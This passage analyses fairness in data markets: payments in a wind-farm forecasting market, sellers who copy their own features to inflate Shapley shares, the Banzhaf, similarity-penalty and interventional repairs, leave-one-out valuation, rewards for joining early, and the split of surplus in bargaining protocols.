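Pinson and colleagues tested the market on realistic simulated output from nine wind farms in South Carolina. Each farm had to predict its own output an hour ahead, and recent measurements from the other farms could help. The researchers used the first 10,000 hours for training and the next 10,000 for testing. One farm acted as the buyer and offered $0.50 per hour in training and $1.50 per hour in testing for each percentage point cut from its squared error. With the other farms' data, its error fell from 2.82% to 2.32% in training, for which it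 paid $2,439, and from 3.09% to 2.53% in testing, for which it paid $8,417. The researchers chose the buyer's prices, so the amounts are weak evidence of what wind data would sell for.

The total improvement held up on new data, but the sellers' shares changed. The third farm earned 32.35% of the training payment and 22.27% of the payment for new data. At its training share, it would have earned about $835 more. When the second farm was the buyer, the improvement itself shrank from 0.52 percentage points in training to 0.27 on new data, so its suppliers together earned about half as much per hour as they would have if the training result had held.

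If fair pay means pay for the contribution actually made, the third farm was paid fairly. But it had no way to insure itself against a bad result, which could be a serious problem for a small seller.

The risk is larger in short deals. Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson (2023) point out in *Bayesian Regression Markets* that the market guarantees only on average that sellers don't lose money and that worthless features earn nothing. Either guarantee can fail in a single round, especially when there are few observations. Even the average guarantee may not carry over from training to new data.

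One proposal is to pay sellers for how much their data changes the forecast instead of how much it reduces the error. Suppose a seller's data moves a forecast from 10 to 12 and the outcome is 10.5. The data made this forecast worse, so a payment based on error would be negative, while a payment based on the change can't fall below zero. However, the sellers' payments then no longer add up to what the buyer pays, and somebody has to cover any shortfall.

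### Sellers who copy their own features

Pinson and colleagues acknowledge that their market may not stop sellers from duplicating data. *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets* (Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson, 2023) shows how a seller can profit from doing so. Two sellers with identical features would each receive half of the revenue. If one of them enters a copy under a false name, the market splits the revenue equally among three features, and the copier collects two-thirds. With K copies, it collects (1 + K)/(2 + K). Nine copies would bring it 91%, although the predictions would be no better.

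There are several repairs. The table shows what they do to a $60,000 payment, with the copier's amount first and the honest seller's second.

| Rule | No copies | One copy | Left unpaid after one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Shapley value | $30,000 / $30,000 | $40,000 / $20,000 | $0 |
| Shapley value with a penalty for similarity | $15,000 / $15,000 | $10,000 / $5,000 | $45,000 |
| Banzhaf value | $30,000 / $30,000 | $30,000 / $15,000 | $15,000 |
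| Shapley value with intervention | $30,000 / $30,000 | $30,000 / $30,000 | $0 |

Agarwal and colleagues, who designed the marketplace in which buyers bid for accuracy, proposed the similarity penalty. In the table, it halves a feature's pay once for each other feature identical to it. This removes the profit from copying, but it also lowers the pay of honest sellers whose data happen to be alike, and half of the money goes unpaid even when nobody copies. The *Banzhaf value* averages what a feature adds to every possible group, giving each group equal weight. It also removes the profit from copying, but its shares don't generally add up to the total. Under both rules, a spiteful seller can still hurt a rival by copying.

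Falconer and colleagues prefer to change how the market measures a model's performance when some features are missing. The usual method fills in the missing features with values that are likely given the others, so a copy earns credit for being correlated with useful data. The "interventional" method draws the missing values without regard to the others, so only features that the fitted model uses earn anything. A noisy copy adds no information, so the model gives it no weight, and copying leaves everybody's pay unchanged.

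This is the most convincing of the repairs, but it has drawbacks. When features are strongly correlated, the method can create impossible customers, such as one with no late payments and a large overdue balance, and nobody knows how the model will behave on them. The proof requires a linear model and some noise in the copy. An honest company whose records are just a noisier version of a rival's would earn nothing, even though the lender could have used those records if the rival had refused to sell.

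A seller's incentive to copy its own data depends on leaving the buyer out of the calculation. Suppose the buyer, a lender, counts as a participant, and two sellers hold identical datasets, either of which is worth $120,000 to the lender. The lender's Shapley value is $80,000, and each seller's is $20,000. If one seller adds a copy, the lender's value rises to $90,000, the copier's total stays at $20,000, and the other seller's falls to $10,000. Identical datasets are substitutes, so most of the benefit of having more sellers goes to the buyer.

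### Cheaper measures and rewards for joining early

Calculating an exact Shapley value requires measuring the model's performance with every combination of sellers, which takes 256 measurements for eight sellers. *OPUS-VFL* (2025), by Madabushi, Khan and colleagues, instead uses *leave-one-out* for vertical federated learning. This method removes one seller at a time and records how much worse the model gets, so eight sellers require only nine measurements.

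Leave-one-out can be seriously wrong about the value of overlapping data. Removing payment history costs the lender $80,000 and removing location costs it $20,000, which adds up to only $100,000 of their $120,000 combined value. If the two datasets were identical, both sellers would get nothing, because the lender could do without either one. If one dataset held the amounts billed and the other the amounts paid, each seller would be credited with the full $120,000, because removing either would lose all of it.

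*OPUS-VFL* works within a fixed reward budget and also rewards sellers for protecting privacy and for the computing they contribute. That may keep a small firm in the project, but pay no longer depends only on what the data add. Madabushi and colleagues report rewards up to 25% higher for sellers that contribute meaningfully, which is a good reason for a seller to join but doesn't show that the split is fair.

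Sellers may also want to keep their data hidden while somebody works out their shares. Peng and colleagues designed a way to calculate the shares from hidden data using secure computation, without a trusted party. They use a version of the Shapley value based on each record's nearest neighbors, which is much faster to calculate than the standard version.

None of these measures depends on when a seller joined. A company that contributes first may wait a long time for its reward, or never receive one if the project fails, and its decision may encourage others to follow. Chen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Time-Aware Fairness in Data Sharing*, argue that such a company should receive more than one that joins later with equally good data.

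Dividing each company's Shapley value by the period in which it joins doesn't work, because a company that joins late can get less than its data would be worth without the project. Suppose two companies' data are worth $20,000 each alone and $100,000 together, so that each has a Shapley value of $50,000. If one joins in period 1 and the other in period 5, the second gets a fifth of its Shapley value, or $10,000.

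The researchers instead divide the project into periods, treat each as a separate collaboration among the companies present, and add up the weighted rewards. They also propose a second method that builds the joining times into the value of the data. Under both, a company receives at least what its own data are worth, and two companies that are both indispensable receive the same amount regardless of when they joined. The rewards are models of varying quality, though the same reasoning could apply to money. The guarantees assume that datasets are worth at least as much together as separately. Payment history and location don't meet this condition if they are the only two bundles, because their separate values add up to $140,000, which is more than they are worth together.

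### Does bargaining in rounds give a fair split?

Cui and colleagues say their bargaining protocol is more effective in achieving "a win-win outcome for both parties". Their simulated deals allow a stricter test. The joint surplus is the buyer's profit plus its payment to the seller. These are the results for random forests when both sides knew the gains in advance.

| Data | Buyer's profit | Payment to seller | Seller's share of the joint surplus | Seller's share after deducting its reserve price |
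|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 170.01 | 2.92 | 2% | 0.04% |
| Credit | 4.06 | 1.42 | 26% | about 1% |
| Adult | 0.63 | 1.76 | 74% | 1–2% |

The shares in the fourth column don't account for the seller's own costs, and they range from almost nothing to three-quarters. With the neural network, they were 2%, 10% and 56%.

The sellers' shares varied mainly because the features' value to the buyer varied, and not because some sellers bargained better. All three payments were between 1.4 and 3, while the value of the features to the buyer ranged from about 2.4 to 173. The figures imply that one unit of performance gain was worth about 1,000 to the buyer on the Titanic and credit data, but only about 80 on the Adult data. If it had also been worth 1,000 on the Adult data, the same payment would have given the seller about 6% of the surplus instead of 74%.

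The last column is more informative, because a seller that receives only its reserve price gains nothing from the deal. On the Titanic data, the final payment rate was 0.37 above the seller's minimum and the base payment was 0.01 above it. With a gain of 17%, the seller received about 0.07 more than its minimum, out of a payment of 2.92. By this measure, the buyer kept nearly all of the benefit on every dataset, including the one where the seller appeared to receive most of it.

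One defense of these results is that both sides agreed to them. Cui and colleagues say that the reserve price protects the seller, who can refuse any quote below it. The seller knows better than an outsider what it gives up by selling, and the buyer does the work of turning better predictions into money. The deals are fair if fairness means only that nobody loses by taking part.

A seller's acceptance shows only that the deal was better than no deal. The buyer makes every quote, and if its utility rate is private, the seller can't tell whether it is accepting 2% of the surplus or 74%. The buyer also raises its quote only until the seller can offer the bundle it wants, so the price ends up near the seller's minimum, however much the features are worth. These shares show that the protocol favors the buyer when the seller follows it honestly, but they don't predict what real sellers would earn,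 because the experimenters chose the reserve prices and utility rates.

The telephone company did no better in the two-round example. A price halfway between its $38,000 minimum for payment history and the data's $100,000 value to the lender would have been $69,000. The company was offered only $50,000 in the first round and got nothing above its minimum in the second.

The company could ask to take turns making offers, or overstate its minimum and risk losing the deal. It could also ask for half of the lender's extra profit, if it could check that figure.
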